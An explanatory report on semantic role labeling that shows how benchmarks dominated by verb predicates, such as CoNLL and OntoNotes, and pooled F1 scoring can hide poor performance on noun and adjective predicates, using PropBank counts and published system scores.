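# Why benchmark scores can mislead about a model's generalisation, with semantic role labeling as the case

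## What is semantic role labeling, and how is it scored?

Semantic role labeling (SRL) is a natural language processing task in which a program finds the words in a sentence that express events, actions or states, and identifies who or what takes part in each one and in what role. People often summarise it as finding "who did what to whom", along with when, where and how. The linguist Charles Fillmore proposed the underlying idea in 1968, and Daniel Gildea and Daniel Jurafsky built the first automatic system around 2000. Researchers have since used the output of SRL systems for question answering, machine translation and summarisation.

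Systems now score high on the standard tests of semantic role labeling (SRL), but Orlando, Conia and Navigli (2023) argue in *Exploring Non-Verbal Predicates in Semantic Role Labeling* that the task is far from solved. Those tests consist mostly of verbs, they argue, while plenty of ordinary text expresses events in other ways. To follow their argument, readers need to know what an SRL system has to produce and how researchers score it.

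Grammar alone does not determine a phrase's semantic role. *The Proposition Bank* (Palmer, Gildea and Kingsbury, 2005) compares "John broke the window" with "The window broke". The window is the object in the first sentence and the subject in the second, but it is the thing that breaks in both. A role label has to stay the same through such changes of wording. The project, PropBank for short, began as hand-written role labels on Wall Street Journal articles. It includes an inventory, which is a dictionary of word senses and their roles. Other inventories exist, but PropBank's is the most popular, and this report uses its notation.

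### Four steps on one sentence

*PriMeSRL-Eval* (Jindal, Rademaker and colleagues, 2023) divides the task into four steps. A sentence adapted from the paper can illustrate them: "Derick broke the window with a hammer last night."

The system begins by finding the predicate, the word that expresses the event. Here it is "broke".

Next it chooses the predicate's sense. PropBank lists several senses for "break", including break.01 (to make something no longer whole) and break.02 (to break in or gain entry). Each sense has its own numbered roles, and a sense together with its roles is called a roleset. The roleset break.01 has five roles: ARG0 is the breaker, ARG1 the thing broken, ARG2 the instrument, ARG3 the number of pieces, and ARG4 whatever the thing breaks away from. A sentence does not have to fill every role.

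The system then finds the arguments, the words or phrases that name the event's participants and circumstances. This sentence has four. Last, the system gives each argument a role.

| Argument | Label | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Derick | ARG0 | breaker |
| the window | ARG1 | thing broken |
| with a hammer | ARG2 | instrument |
| last night | ARGM-TMP | time |

Labels that start with ARGM are for modifiers such as time (TMP), place (LOC) and manner (MNR), and they mean the same thing for every predicate. The meaning of a numbered label can depend on the verb, because Palmer and her co-authors thought a universal list of roles too difficult to define and so defined roles verb by verb. ARG0 is generally the agent and ARG1 the thing acted on, but the higher numbers follow no rule across verbs. ARG2 is an instrument for break.01. In the *English PropBank Annotation Guidelines* by Bonial, Bonn and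 colleagues (2015), it is the destination for leave.01 ("Mary left the room") and the person who benefits for leave.02 ("Mary left her daughter-in-law her pearls in her will").

A mistake in choosing the sense therefore changes what the role labels mean. A system that wrongly picks break.02 may still label "the window" ARG1, but the label then refers to a role in a different event. But the sense distinctions are coarse. Palmer and colleagues report that only about a fifth of the verbs in the original Wall Street Journal material had more than one roleset, and that human annotators agreed on the right one 94% of the time.

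### The same event as a verb, a noun or an adjective

Nothing in the four steps requires the predicate to be a verb. Consider three ways of describing one state of affairs:

- The villagers *fear* the flood.
- The villagers' *fear* of the flood is growing.
- The villagers are *afraid* of the flood.

The predicate is a verb, then a noun, then an adjective. This word class is called the predicate type, which can be verbal, nominal or adjectival. In each case the villagers are ARG0 and the flood is ARG1. PropBank originally covered only verbs. Its editors later added separate entries for the noun "fear" and the adjective "afraid", then merged all three into the single roleset fear.01 in 2017. *PropBank Comes of Age* (Pradhan, Bonn and colleagues, 2022) describes this history. Actions work the same way. The troops and the city have the same roles in "the troops' destruction of the city" as in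 "the troops destroyed the city".

Nouns bring their own difficulties. Many are not predicates, and some are predicates only in certain uses. Bonial and colleagues contrast "the building on the left", where "building" means an object, with "the building of the Eiffel Tower", where it means an event. Word order is also a less reliable guide to roles than it is with verbs. The broadcaster is ARG0 in both "Channel Nine's broadcast of the nightly news" and "the nightly news broadcast of Channel Nine", although it comes first in one phrase and last in the other.

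A system that analyses only verbs misses events expressed by nouns. Orlando and colleagues illustrate this with the headline "Sensational robbery at the bank during the night: two suspects on the loose!" The predicate is "robbery", and its arguments, with their PropBank labels, are "sensational" (an attribute of the robbery, ARGM-ADJ), "at the bank" (the place, ARGM-LOC), "during the night" (the time, ARGM-TMP) and "two suspects" (the agents, ARG0). The headline has no verb, so the system finds no predicate, and without a predicate it can't label any arguments. The same system could analyse "Two suspects robbed the bank during the night", where the predicate is a verb. Events expressed by nouns are common in headlines, blog titles, short messages, tweets and dialogue.

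### Precision, recall and F1

To score a system, researchers compare its output with reference labels that human annotators have written for the same sentences. Carreras and Màrquez (2005) set out the standard measures in *Introduction to the CoNLL-2005 Shared Task*. An argument counts as correct only if the system has picked out exactly the right words and given them the right role. There is no partial credit for half a phrase. Three numbers follow:

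precision = correct arguments returned ÷ all arguments returned

recall = correct arguments returned ÷ all arguments in the reference labels

F1 = (2 × precision × recall) ÷ (precision + recall)

Precision falls when a system returns wrong answers, and recall falls when it misses correct ones. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, which is closer to the lower score than an ordinary average is. SRL papers usually give all three on a scale of 0 to 100.

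Suppose a test consists of the sentence about Derick and the robbery headline. Each has four arguments, so the reference labels contain eight. A verb-only system returns four arguments for the first sentence, but wrongly labels "with a hammer" as a modifier of manner, and returns nothing for the headline. Three of its four answers are correct, so precision is 75, and it has found three of the eight arguments, so recall is 37.5. F1 is then (2 × 75 × 37.5) ÷ (75 + 37.5), or 50. If the annotators had labelled only the arguments of verbs, the reference labels would not include the headline's four arguments. The same output would then have a recall of 75 and an F1 of 75.

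The scorer adds up these counts over the entire test set before dividing. The result is a pooled F1, also known as micro F1. Every argument has equal weight, so the most common kinds of argument have the most total weight. Carreras and Màrquez excluded verbs from the count. PropBank also labels the verb as part of each structure, but their task told systems where the verbs were, so giving credit for finding them would have overestimated performance.

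Choosing the predicate's sense is a separate task from labelling its arguments, and many papers report a separate F1 for it. The official scoring programs differ on this, and Jindal and colleagues criticise how they treat a wrong sense.

### Training sets, test sets and benchmarks

Modern SRL systems learn from a set of labelled sentences called the training set. Researchers usually keep a second, smaller set for adjusting the system's settings, and a test set that the system does not see until the final scoring. A benchmark is a published test set with a scoring rule, and generally a matching training set, so that different groups can compare results. The CoNLL-2005 benchmark has 39,832 training sentences and 2,416 in its main test set, all from the Wall Street Journal.

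The three benchmarks that matter most here come from the Conference on Computational Natural Language Learning (CoNLL), which runs a yearly competition on a common task. CoNLL-2005 tests only verbs, in Wall Street Journal articles and a small sample of fiction. CoNLL-2009 tests verbs and nouns, but takes their labels from two inventories. CoNLL-2012 draws its test set from OntoNotes 5.0, a larger corpus that adds broadcasts, telephone conversations and web text. It has almost no adjectival predicates.

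Scores have risen a good deal. The best of the 19 systems in the 2005 competition reached an F1 of 79.4 on the Wall Street Journal test. Jindal and colleagues compared systems on the English part of CoNLL-2009, and the best, from 2021, had an F1 of 90.2 for arguments under the official scorer.

### Four kinds of generalisation

Generalisation is a system's ability to handle cases that differ from those in its training set. The word covers several abilities, because a case can differ in several ways.

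The smallest difference between training and test data is a new sentence. The training set has many examples of "break" in the sense of break.01, and the system must label a new one from the same newspaper. Every benchmark tests this, since its test sentences are not in the training set, and the scores above mostly measure it.

A new predicate sense, one whose roleset is in the inventory but appears in no training sentence, is harder for the system. It may be able to apply what it learned about ARG0 and ARG1 from other verbs, but what it learned about ARG2 helps little when ARG2 means an instrument in one roleset and a destination in another. A test set drawn from the same source as the training set will contain few new senses, so Orlando and colleagues created PB-Unseen, a test set of example sentences for over 4,000 senses that do not occur in OntoNotes.

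A system may also face new predicate types, as when it was trained on verbs and has to label nouns or adjectives. This differs from facing a new sense, because a system that learned fear.01 from the verb already has the roleset it needs for "afraid" and lacks only training on adjectives. Often, though, the two difficulties occur together. PropBank has separate rolesets for "steal" and "theft", steal.01 and theft.01, and doesn't link them, so a system can't learn from the inventory that a thief plays the same part in each.

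The remaining difference is genre. The CoNLL-2005 organisers added 426 sentences from the Brown corpus, a collection of American prose, to test how well systems trained on financial news could label fiction. All 19 systems scored lower on the fiction, by about 10 points of F1, and the winner fell from 79.4 to 67.8. A crude baseline of seven hand-written rules scored higher on the fiction than on the newspaper text (43.3 against 37.1), so the fiction was not simply harder to label. Carreras and Màrquez attributed most of the drop to the parsers and other grammatical tools the systems relied on, which had also been trained on the Wall Street Journal.

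That cannot be the whole explanation. In 2022 Pradhan and colleagues tested a neural system that uses no parser. It had been trained on OntoNotes, and with PropBank's revised labels it scored an F1 of 83.2 on the OntoNotes test set and 77.3 on a Brown test set. All the predicates in their Brown data are verbs, so unfamiliar noun and adjective predicates cannot account for the lower score. The same system scored 80.5 on the English Web Treebank, which includes blogs, emails and reviews. That text comes from different sources than OntoNotes and has a much larger share of adjectival predicates, and a single F1 score does not show how much of the drop is due to each difference.

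## Which predicates do the standard benchmarks contain?

A system's F1 score is a poor measure of how it handles adjectives if the test set contains hardly any. Two measures of what a test set contains often give different results.

Token share is the percentage of a corpus's annotated predicate occurrences that belong to one predicate type. If 940 of 1,000 annotated predicates are verbs, verbs have a token share of 94%. Roleset coverage is the number of distinct rolesets in a test set. Ten uses of "broke" in the sense of break.01 add ten to the count of verbs, but only one to roleset coverage.

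A test set can have balanced token shares but poor coverage of rolesets, or the reverse. For example, the token shares look balanced in a set with 500 verbs, 300 nouns and 200 adjectives, but if every noun is either "theft" or "destruction", the set tests only two noun rolesets. In a set with 940 verbs and 60 nouns, each noun with its own roleset, nouns have a token share of just 6%, but the set covers thirty times as many noun rolesets. Token share affects the headline score because pooled F1 gives the most weight to whatever occurs most often. Coverage matters because a system may be reliable on a few hundred common senses and very poor on the thousands that the test never includes.

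### Occurrences by predicate type

*The New Propbank* (O'Gorman, Pradhan and colleagues, 2018) counts the predicates in PropBank's English corpora by word class, and Pradhan and colleagues published an updated count in 2022. The token shares below are calculated from these counts, which cover each whole corpus, including both the training and test parts.

| Corpus | Text | Verbs | Nouns | Adjectives | Token share (%), verbs / nouns / adjectives |
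|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoNLL-2012 | news, broadcasts, telephone, web | 319,239 | 20,305 | 0 | 94.0 / 6.0 / 0 |
| OntoNotes, full | as above | 349,352 | 40,163 | 750 | 89.5 / 10.3 / 0.2 |
| English Web Treebank | blogs, emails, reviews | 44,736 | 9,453 | 3,305 | 77.8 / 16.4 / 5.7 |
| BOLT | text messages, chat, forums, conversation | 132,642 | 18,839 | 10,957 | 81.7 / 11.6 / 6.7 |
| Brown | fiction, letters | 15,646 | 0 | 0 | 100 / 0 / 0 |
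| LORELEI | mostly newswire | 18,871 | 4,089 | 780 | 79.5 / 17.2 / 3.3 |
| Flickr | image captions | 5,897 | 551 | 51 | 90.7 / 8.5 / 0.8 |
| ClearEarth | earth science | 10,070 | 5,713 | 468 | 62.0 / 35.2 / 2.9 |
| SHARP | clinical notes | 27,667 | 15,807 | 0 | 63.6 / 36.4 / 0 |
| THYME | clinical notes | 49,649 | 17,906 | 756 | 72.7 / 26.2 / 1.1 |

CoNLL-2012, the most used version of OntoNotes, has nearly sixteen verb predicates for every noun predicate and no adjective predicates. Verbs are the majority in every corpus, but their share varies widely. In the SHARP clinical notes, more than a third of the predicates are nouns, six times the share in CoNLL-2012. Someone who wanted to use an SRL system on medical records would learn very little from a CoNLL-2012 score about how well the system handles those nouns.

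The Brown corpus has no noun or adjective predicates in the table only because nobody annotated them. Novelists use words like "afraid" and "destruction" as often as other writers do. The same must be true of adjectives in the SHARP clinical notes, which have none among their 43,474 predicates, while THYME, also made up of clinical notes, has 756.

### Distinct rolesets by predicate type

To measure coverage, Orlando and colleagues counted the distinct rolesets in the test sets of CoNLL-2009 and OntoNotes, and in two sets of their own. PB-Examples consists of the example sentences in the PropBank inventory, and PB-Unseen is the subset of PB-Examples whose senses do not occur in OntoNotes.

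| Test set | With verbs | With nouns | With adjectives | Distinct rolesets in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoNLL-2009 | 1,090 | 1,337 | 0 | 2,427 |
| OntoNotes | 2,215 | 782 | 3 | 2,490 |
| PB-Examples | 5,465 | 1,384 | 1,599 | 7,481 |
| PB-Unseen | 2,457 | 469 | 1,389 | 4,001 |

The three columns add up to more than the total for every dataset except CoNLL-2009, because one roleset can serve several word classes. If a test set contains both the verb "fear" and the noun "fear", fear.01 is counted in both the verb and noun columns but only once in the total. In OntoNotes, the columns add up to 3,000, but there are only 2,490 rolesets. Almost all of the surplus of 510 comes from rolesets that occur with both a verb and a noun, since only three occur with an adjective. About 65% of the noun rolesets in that test set therefore also occur there as verbs. CoNLL-2009 has no surplus because its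 verbs and nouns take their labels from separate inventories, so they cannot share a roleset even when they describe the same event.

Nouns are much more common when counted by roleset rather than by occurrence. They make up about a tenth of the predicate occurrences in OntoNotes, but 31% of the rolesets in its test set occur with a noun. In CoNLL-2009, more rolesets belong to nouns than to verbs. Adjectives are nearly absent from both datasets by either measure.

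The percentage of PropBank's rolesets that each test set contains depends on which edition of the inventory is used. O'Gorman and colleagues count 10,183 rolesets, after the editors had merged entries across word classes. *Declarative by Design, Assistable Only by Convention* (2026), a paper on software frameworks that uses PropBank as a reference vocabulary, reports a more recent and smaller count of 9,533 from the Unified Verb Index. On these figures, the OntoNotes test set contains 24% to 26% of the inventory, PB-Examples 73% to 78%, and PB-Unseen 39% to 42%. CoNLL-2009 has no comparable percentage because more than half of its rolesets are not PropBank's.

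About three quarters of PropBank's senses do not affect an OntoNotes score. Many of them are verb senses. The OntoNotes test set has 2,215 verb rolesets and PB-Examples has 5,465, so the test set omits most of PropBank's verb senses even though nine in ten OntoNotes predicates are verbs. Adding the training data would not close the gap, since 4,001 of the 7,481 rolesets in PB-Examples occur nowhere in OntoNotes. OntoNotes lacks 1,389 (87%) of the 1,599 rolesets that PB-Examples illustrates with an adjective, compared with 45% for verbs and 34% for nouns. The noun figure is lowest because a noun's roleset counts as present even if OntoNotes contains only the matching verb.

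Any modest sample of running text is likely to have low coverage, because a few predicates are very common and thousands are rare. *GLEN* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2023) converted existing PropBank annotations into a dataset of 205,045 event mentions with 3,465 event types, and set aside about 5% of the documents for testing. That test set has 8,290 mentions but includes only 1,334 of the types, or 38%. Most rare types are missing because the test set has too little text. The documents were ordinary and the split was by document, so the procedure did not select against rare events.

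PB-Examples avoids this problem because lexicographers wrote or chose a sentence for each sense, whether or not the sense was common. Its token shares therefore reflect the lexicographers' choices rather than any actual kind of text. Its coverage of nouns is also thinner than its size suggests. O'Gorman and colleagues count 3,934 rolesets that have a noun form, but PB-Examples includes noun examples for only 1,384. An entry that covers both a verb and a noun may have examples of only the verb.

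Roleset coverage has its own weakness, because it counts a roleset that occurs once the same as one that occurs a thousand times. O'Gorman and colleagues give the case of "appeal", which can mean a legal request, a plea or an attraction. Before the merger, each of its three verb senses had at least twenty training examples, while the three noun senses and the adjective "appealing" had fewer than six each. All seven would count as covered, though a system has far fewer examples to learn from for the noun senses and the adjective.

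### Why the annotators began with verbs

*Dancing with Deer* (Bonial, Bonn and Tayyar Madabushi, 2025) attributes PropBank's early focus on verbs to an assumption from Chomskyan generative grammar that each clause has a single head, a verb, which assigns the roles. On that view, a noun such as "walk" in "take a walk" is an argument of the verb and has no participants of its own.

Benchmarks also favoured verbs because they are easier to annotate. A program that tags parts of speech can find nearly all the verbs in a text, but someone has to decide case by case whether a noun such as "building" means an event or an object. In *QANom* (Klein, Mamou and colleagues, 2020), trained crowdworkers examined 32,182 nouns that had a related verb and judged that only 14,243 of them (44%) described an event in context. Separate groups of workers also agreed less often when marking the arguments of nouns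 (an F1 of 77 between groups) than comparable groups had for verbs (84).

NomBank, a separate project at New York University, annotates nouns in the same Wall Street Journal text that PropBank covers. Its team began writing the specification in January 2003 and released a first version in December 2007. For nouns that come from verbs, such as "proof", NomBank reuses the verb's roles, but it also has many entries with no counterpart in PropBank. CoNLL-2009 took its noun labels from NomBank.

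PropBank's editors began annotating event nouns during the OntoNotes project. From about 2012, they added adjectives and more nouns to support Abstract Meaning Representation (AMR), a project that represents the meaning of a sentence as a graph and uses PropBank's rolesets. Bonial, Bonn and colleagues (2014) describe this extension in *PropBank: Semantics of New Predicate Types* and state that predicates other than verbs had "previously gone without annotation". CoNLL-2012, which became the standard benchmark, predates the addition of adjectives and so contains none as predicates. The English Web Treebank and BOLT received their role labels later, so adjectives make up some 6% or 7% of their predicates.

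Newer projects have repeated the sequence. Davidov, Slobodkin and colleagues (2026), in *Effective QA-driven Annotation of Predicate-Argument Relations Across Languages*, built training data for Hebrew, Russian and French that use questions and answers instead of role labels. The data cover verbs and event nouns. The researchers leave adjectives for future work, although an English scheme for adjectives already exists.

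### How annotation rules change the shares

The dates of these decisions suggest that token shares depend on the annotators' rules as well as on the language. The two OntoNotes rows in the first table allow a rough test. Between the CoNLL-2012 release and the full, revised corpus, the number of annotated verbs grew by 9% and the number of annotated nouns by 98%. If all the growth in verbs came from additional text, that text should also have added about 9% to the nouns, or fewer than 2,000. The actual increase was 19,858, so nearly all of it must come from annotators marking nouns they had previously passed over. The noun share rose from 6% to 10%, although the text itself changed little.

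A change in the annotation rules can also move an occurrence from one column to another. The annotators of PropBank 1.0 marked "take" as the predicate of "take a walk". Later annotators mark "walk" as the predicate and give "take" a special label as a light verb, meaning a verb that has a grammatical role but adds little meaning. PropBank's corpora have 5,329 cases of this kind, all counted in the noun column.

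The treatment of function words has a larger effect. PropBank has rolesets for the linking verb "be" and the auxiliary "have", whereas AMR omits both because they add little meaning. O'Gorman and colleagues recounted the predicates in OntoNotes, the English Web Treebank and BOLT using only the rolesets that AMR uses. Verb occurrences fell by a third, from 526,730 to 349,783, but noun occurrences fell by only 7%, so the noun share rose from 11% to 15%. Verbs therefore dominate PropBank partly because it includes "be" and "have", which few people have in mind when they ask whether a system understands events.

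The choice of which nouns to include matters most. PropBank's editors look for nouns that express an event or a changing situation, such as "invasion", "kidnapping" and "assistance". NomBank's annotators include any noun that takes arguments, so they also mark "brother" in "John's older brother" and "set" in "a set of meetings". Meyers (2024), in *Semantic Role Labeling of NomBank Partitives*, estimates that NomBank has about 8,000 noun predicates, including some 500 partitives like "percent" in "5 percent of the price". O'Gorman and colleagues found that PropBank covers only 30% of NomBank's nouns. They argue that it still has most of the ones that express events, and random samples of the nouns found only in NomBank, such as "pirate", "mound" and "glamour", support this.

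Under the broader rule, nouns make up an estimated 40% of the predicates in the Wall Street Journal text, even without the partitives. *Nominalizations*, a set of project notes hosted by the University of Illinois, lists 50,612 occurrences of nominalisations and 22,583 of a class of similar nouns in NomBank's training data. Pradhan and colleagues put the verbs in the original PropBank at just over 110,000, which makes about two nouns for every three verbs. The estimate is rough because the noun figure covers only the training portion and the verb figure covers the whole corpus, but correcting for that would raise the noun share. Financial news annotated in this way has a higher share of noun predicates than the clinical notes in the first table.

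Even NomBank leaves out some event nouns. Its annotators skip nouns that have no explicit arguments in the sentence, so "explosion" in "There was an explosion" may not be counted. Klein and colleagues include such nouns because, they argue, a program for detecting events needs to find them even when the sentence does not name the participants.

The number of adjectives in a dataset also depends on what its creators decide to include. Zhan and colleagues removed mental events such as belief and doubt, which writers often express with adjectives like "sure" and "doubtful", before counting the words that signal events in their dataset. They report that over 96% of those words are verbs or nouns, compared with 94% and 90% in two earlier event datasets, MAVEN and ACE 2005. Removing mental events may partly explain why so few of the words are adjectives.

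### Do headlines, tweets and dialogue have more non-verbal predicates?

Orlando and colleagues assert that non-verbal predicates are less frequent in the benchmarks than in newspaper headlines, dialogues and tweets, but they give only an example and no counts. *NounAtlas* (Navigli, Lo Pinto and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar claim about headlines, blog titles and short messages, also with an example headline and no counts. The claim is plausible, and parts of it can be checked with the corpora described above.

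The nearest evidence for dialogue is BOLT, which contains text messages, chat, forum posts and translated conversations. Some 18% of its predicates are nouns or adjectives, three times the figure for CoNLL-2012. But BOLT's annotators marked adjectives and CoNLL-2012's did not, so the comparison cannot separate differences in language from differences in annotation rules. The English Web Treebank and LORELEI, which is mostly newswire, are fairer baselines because they also include both nouns and adjectives. Their non-verbal shares are 22% and 21%, slightly above BOLT's. BOLT has more adjectives than either, but clearly fewer nouns (12%, against 16% and 17%). On these figures, people chatting do not seem to use more event nouns than journalists, though the BOLT figures combine chat with forum posts, which may be quite different.

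The evidence on headlines is about grammar, because no PropBank corpus contains them as a separate genre. *Weakly Supervised Headline Dependency Parsing* (Benton, Shi and colleagues, 2023) analysed 1,055 English headlines. They had fewer articles, auxiliaries and linking verbs than web text and a corpus of mixed genres, and larger percentages of subjects and objects. Some of that increase occurs because removing small words raises the percentage of everything else. But grammatical objects depend on verbs, so the headlines would not have many objects if most of them were verbless. Many headlines that look verbless have only lost an auxiliary. For example, "Two suspects arrested" is short for "Two suspects were arrested", and Benton and colleagues treat "arrested" as its main verb.

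The missing auxiliaries would, however, affect a count under PropBank's rules. A headline writer who drops "were" removes one verb occurrence, so the non-verbal share goes up even if the writer uses no more event nouns than anyone else. The sample may also understate how common verbless headlines are. Its 1,055 headlines include 600 from a collection whose compilers kept only grammatical and informative headlines, and 455 from the *New York Times*, many of whose headlines read like full sentences. Benton and colleagues warn that conventions differ between outlets. Nobody appears to have measured how common headlines like the one about the bank robbery are.

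There is less evidence for tweets. *Event Detection from Social Media for Epidemic Prediction* (2024) tells annotators that the word signalling an event is usually the main verb, and treats nouns as a second case. This is an instruction rather than a finding, and it affects which words are marked. In "got a fever", annotators are to mark "got", where others might well have chosen "fever". Brevity alone does not seem to favour nouns. The Flickr captions are very short, with about 1.3 predicates each, and 91% of those are verbs.

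Event nouns are also common in more ordinary text. Klein and colleagues annotated 10,188 sentences from Wikipedia and Wikinews, which contain an average of 1.4 event nouns each. The average is 1.6 in the portion that two workers annotated and a third reviewed. Every sentence had at least one noun that might describe an event, so the average for all sentences would be lower. For comparison, the original PropBank has about 2.2 verbs per sentence. Even allowing for the selection, 6% seems too low for the share of predicates that are nouns in everyday news writing, and the argument that benchmarks neglect nouns doesn't depend on headlines or tweets.

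PropBank's counts do show an unusually high share of nouns in technical writing, which Orlando and colleagues do not mention. Nouns are 26% of the predicates in the clinical corpus THYME, 36% in a second clinical corpus and 35% in the earth science texts. Doctors compress procedures and symptoms into noun phrases. Pradhan and colleagues give the example "We will order him a pre-op ECG", in which "order" is the only verb with a roleset in their analysis, but "ECG", "op" and even the prefix "pre" have rolesets too. PropBank's editors added many such medical entries for the THYME project after 2017, because they had decided that diseases and surgical procedures behave like events in a patient's history. The THYME counts had already appeared in the 2018 paper by O'Gorman and colleagues, so they probably leave out most of these additions, and the share of nouns under the current rules is likely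 to be higher than 26%.

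## How does a skewed test set inflate the overall score?

Common kinds of item count most towards pooled F1, and systems also tend to handle them best. Harbecke, Chen and colleagues (2022) observe in *Why only Micro-F1?* that models are rarely better on classes with fewer examples. The overall score is therefore usually close to a system's best result. A little algebra on published scores shows how close.

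### Pooled F1 as a weighted mean

Putting the definitions of precision and recall into the formula for F1 gives a simpler version, equivalent to the one in *Learning to Weight for Text Classification* (2019):

F1 = 2 × correct arguments ÷ (reference arguments + returned arguments)

The earlier test consisted of the sentence about Derick and the robbery headline. The verb-only system returned four arguments, three of them correct, and the reference labels contained eight. Its F1 is therefore (2 × 3) ÷ (4 + 8), or 50%.

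The same formula works for each group of items. On the verb sentence the system has an F1 of 6 ÷ 8, or 75, and on the headline it has 0 ÷ 4, or zero. Adding up the top and bottom of these fractions separately gives 6 ÷ 12 again. In general:

pooled F1 = the sum, over all groups, of (weight of the group × F1 of the group)

weight of a group = (reference + returned arguments in the group) ÷ (reference + returned arguments in all groups)

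The verb sentence has a weight of 8/12 and the headline 4/12, so the overall score is 75 × 8/12 = 50. The headline contains half of the reference arguments but has only a third of the weight, because a group's weight depends partly on the system's output and the system returned nothing for the headline.

The weights are never negative and add up to 1, so pooled F1 must lie between the lowest and the highest group score. This holds only if every counted item belongs to exactly one group, so the range is a useful check on published tables. *Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems* (2023) develops more general checks. In Orlando and colleagues' results on PB-Unseen, four totals are higher than all three scores for verbs, nouns and adjectives. Either those totals include items outside the three groups, or they were pooled differently, or some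 of the figures are wrong. Their OntoNotes results pass the check.

### One system trained three ways

Those results come from CN-22, a leading system of its time, which Conia and Navigli (2022) describe in *Probing for Predicate Argument Structures in Pretrained Language Models*. It starts from a language model such as BERT, trained on large amounts of unlabelled text, which turns each word into a list of numbers that depends on the context. CN-22 takes a weighted average of these numbers across all the model's layers, learning one set of weights for choosing senses and another for labelling arguments. Further networks then process the sentence in both directions, combine each word's numbers with the predicate's, and assign the roles.

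Orlando and colleagues trained three versions of CN-22: one on the verb predicates in OntoNotes, one on the noun predicates, and one on both. They tested each version on the OntoNotes test set and reported F1 separately for senses and roles.

| Training data | Senses: verbs | Senses: nouns | Senses: all | Roles: verbs | Roles: nouns | Roles: all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbs only | 95.4 | 83.5 | 94.1 | 84.7 | 16.4 | 80.2 |
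| Nouns only | 47.6 | 96.5 | 53.4 | 11.2 | 72.8 | 16.2 |
| Verbs and nouns | 95.4 | 96.5 | 95.6 | 84.7 | 76.1 | 84.1 |

The version trained only on verbs has an overall role score of 80.2, but its F1 on the arguments of nouns is 16.4. The version trained only on nouns does about as badly on the arguments of verbs, with an F1 of 11.2, but its overall score is 16.2. Each version does fairly well on the predicate type it was trained on, so the 64-point difference between their overall scores is mostly due to the mix of verbs and nouns in the test set.

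With only two groups, the noun weight follows from the three role scores:

noun weight = (verb F1 − overall F1) ÷ (verb F1 − noun F1) = (84.7 − 80.2) ÷ (84.7 − 16.4) = 6.6%

The same calculation gives 8.1% for the nouns-only version and 7.0% for the version trained on both. Because the published scores are rounded, the 7.0% figure could be anywhere from about 6% to 8%, but rounding can't explain the gap between 6.6% and 8.1%. That gap is probably because the nouns-only version returns fewer arguments for verbs, which lowers the verbs' weight.

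These weights are below the nouns' token share, which is about 10% in the full OntoNotes corpus. The sense scores of the verbs-only version imply a noun weight of 10.9%, close to the token share, as expected when each predicate counts once. Role scores count arguments, and comparing the two weights suggests that a noun in this test set has only about 60% as many labelled arguments as a verb. Nouns therefore affect the role score even less than their share of predicates would suggest.

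Adding the noun training data raises the noun score by 59.7 points, from 16.4 to 76.1, and leaves the verb score unchanged. The overall score rises by 3.9 points, from 80.2 to 84.1. Someone who saw only the overall scores might reasonably think the second system was a slight improvement on the first.

The verbs-only version would probably have scored higher by ignoring nouns. Suppose that 7% of the reference arguments belong to nouns, and that the system returns as many verb arguments as the reference labels contain. Returning no noun arguments would then lower its noun F1 from 16.4 to zero but raise its overall score from 80.2 to about 81.6, because most of its noun answers are wrong and they lower the overall score more than the few correct ones raise it. An extra answer raises pooled F1 only if its chance of being right is more than half the current score, or about 40% for a system scoring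 80. A system can therefore do worse than another on nouns and no better on verbs, yet still get a higher overall score.

### When the ranking depends on the mix

The mix of verbs and nouns in a test set can decide which of two systems ranks first. Suppose system A has an F1 of 86 on verbs and 40 on nouns, while system B has 84 on verbs and 65 on nouns. For simplicity, assume that the verb and noun weights are the same for both systems.

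| Noun weight | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| 6.6% (as for the verbs-only CN-22) | 83.0 | 82.7 |
| 7.4% | 82.6 | 82.6 |
| 25% | 74.5 | 79.3 |
| 50% (equal weights) | 63.0 | 74.5 |

Under the benchmark's weighting, A's two-point lead on verbs outweighs B's 25-point lead on nouns. B moves ahead once nouns exceed 7.4% of the weight, and it leads by 11.5 points at equal weights. A's lead on the benchmark is narrow enough that a slightly different sample of news articles could reverse it.

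Which ranking is correct depends on the target distribution, the mix of cases that a system will meet in use. Harbecke and colleagues note that pooled scoring makes sense if the test set has a representative mix. If a company's documents have the same mix as OntoNotes, A is the slightly better choice. But a hospital that wants to analyse clinical notes, where more than a quarter of the predicates may be nouns, would very likely be better off with B.

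*A Simple and Accurate Syntax-Agnostic Neural Model for Dependency-based Semantic Role Labeling* (Marcheggiani, Frolov and Titov, 2017) compares its system with PathLSTM, from *Neural Semantic Role Labeling with Dependency Path Embeddings* (Roth and Lapata, 2016). Both scored 87.7 overall on CoNLL-2009, but the tie hides small differences. The 2017 system was slightly better on verbs (86.4 against 86.1), while PathLSTM was better on every kind of noun role except ARG0.

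These totals are also higher than the systems' scores for either verb or noun arguments because the official CoNLL-2009 scorer counts predicate senses along with arguments. Senses are a third, easier group of items, so the totals don't break the rule about bounds.

A larger example comes from relation classification, the task of deciding how two things named in a sentence are related. Harbecke and colleagues compared two systems on the TACRED benchmark. The systems' pooled scores were 71.5 and 72.5. When every relation had equal weight, however common it was, they scored 43.1 and 60.3, so the second system's lead grew from 1 point to 17.2.

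### What the leaderboard rewards

When nouns make up 6.6% of the overall score's weight, a one-point gain on verbs raises the score as much as a 14-point gain on nouns. Researchers who want a higher overall score will gain more by working on verbs, unless progress on nouns is at least 14 times as easy.

Small gains matter because SRL papers often report them as advances. In 2016, Roth and Lapata reported a new best result on the CoNLL-2009 test set, improving on the previous best by 0.4 points for a single model and 0.2 for a combination of models. To gain 0.4 points overall on OntoNotes, a team could improve its verb score by less than half a point or its noun score by about six points.

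Most of the possible gain in the overall score also lies in verbs. The version of CN-22 trained on both verbs and nouns is 15.9 points short of a perfect role score. Labelling nouns perfectly would add only about 1.7 of those points, even though the model scores 8.6 points lower on nouns than on verbs. The remaining 14.2 would have to come from verbs.

It is harder to establish whether researchers have responded to these incentives. Orlando and colleagues note that there is little work on non-verbal predicates and suggest that the design of the datasets may be the reason. They also write that the predominance of verbs often overshadows progress on other predicates, and the small effect of a 59.7-point improvement supports this. But nouns are harder to annotate, and many researchers may have found verbs more interesting.

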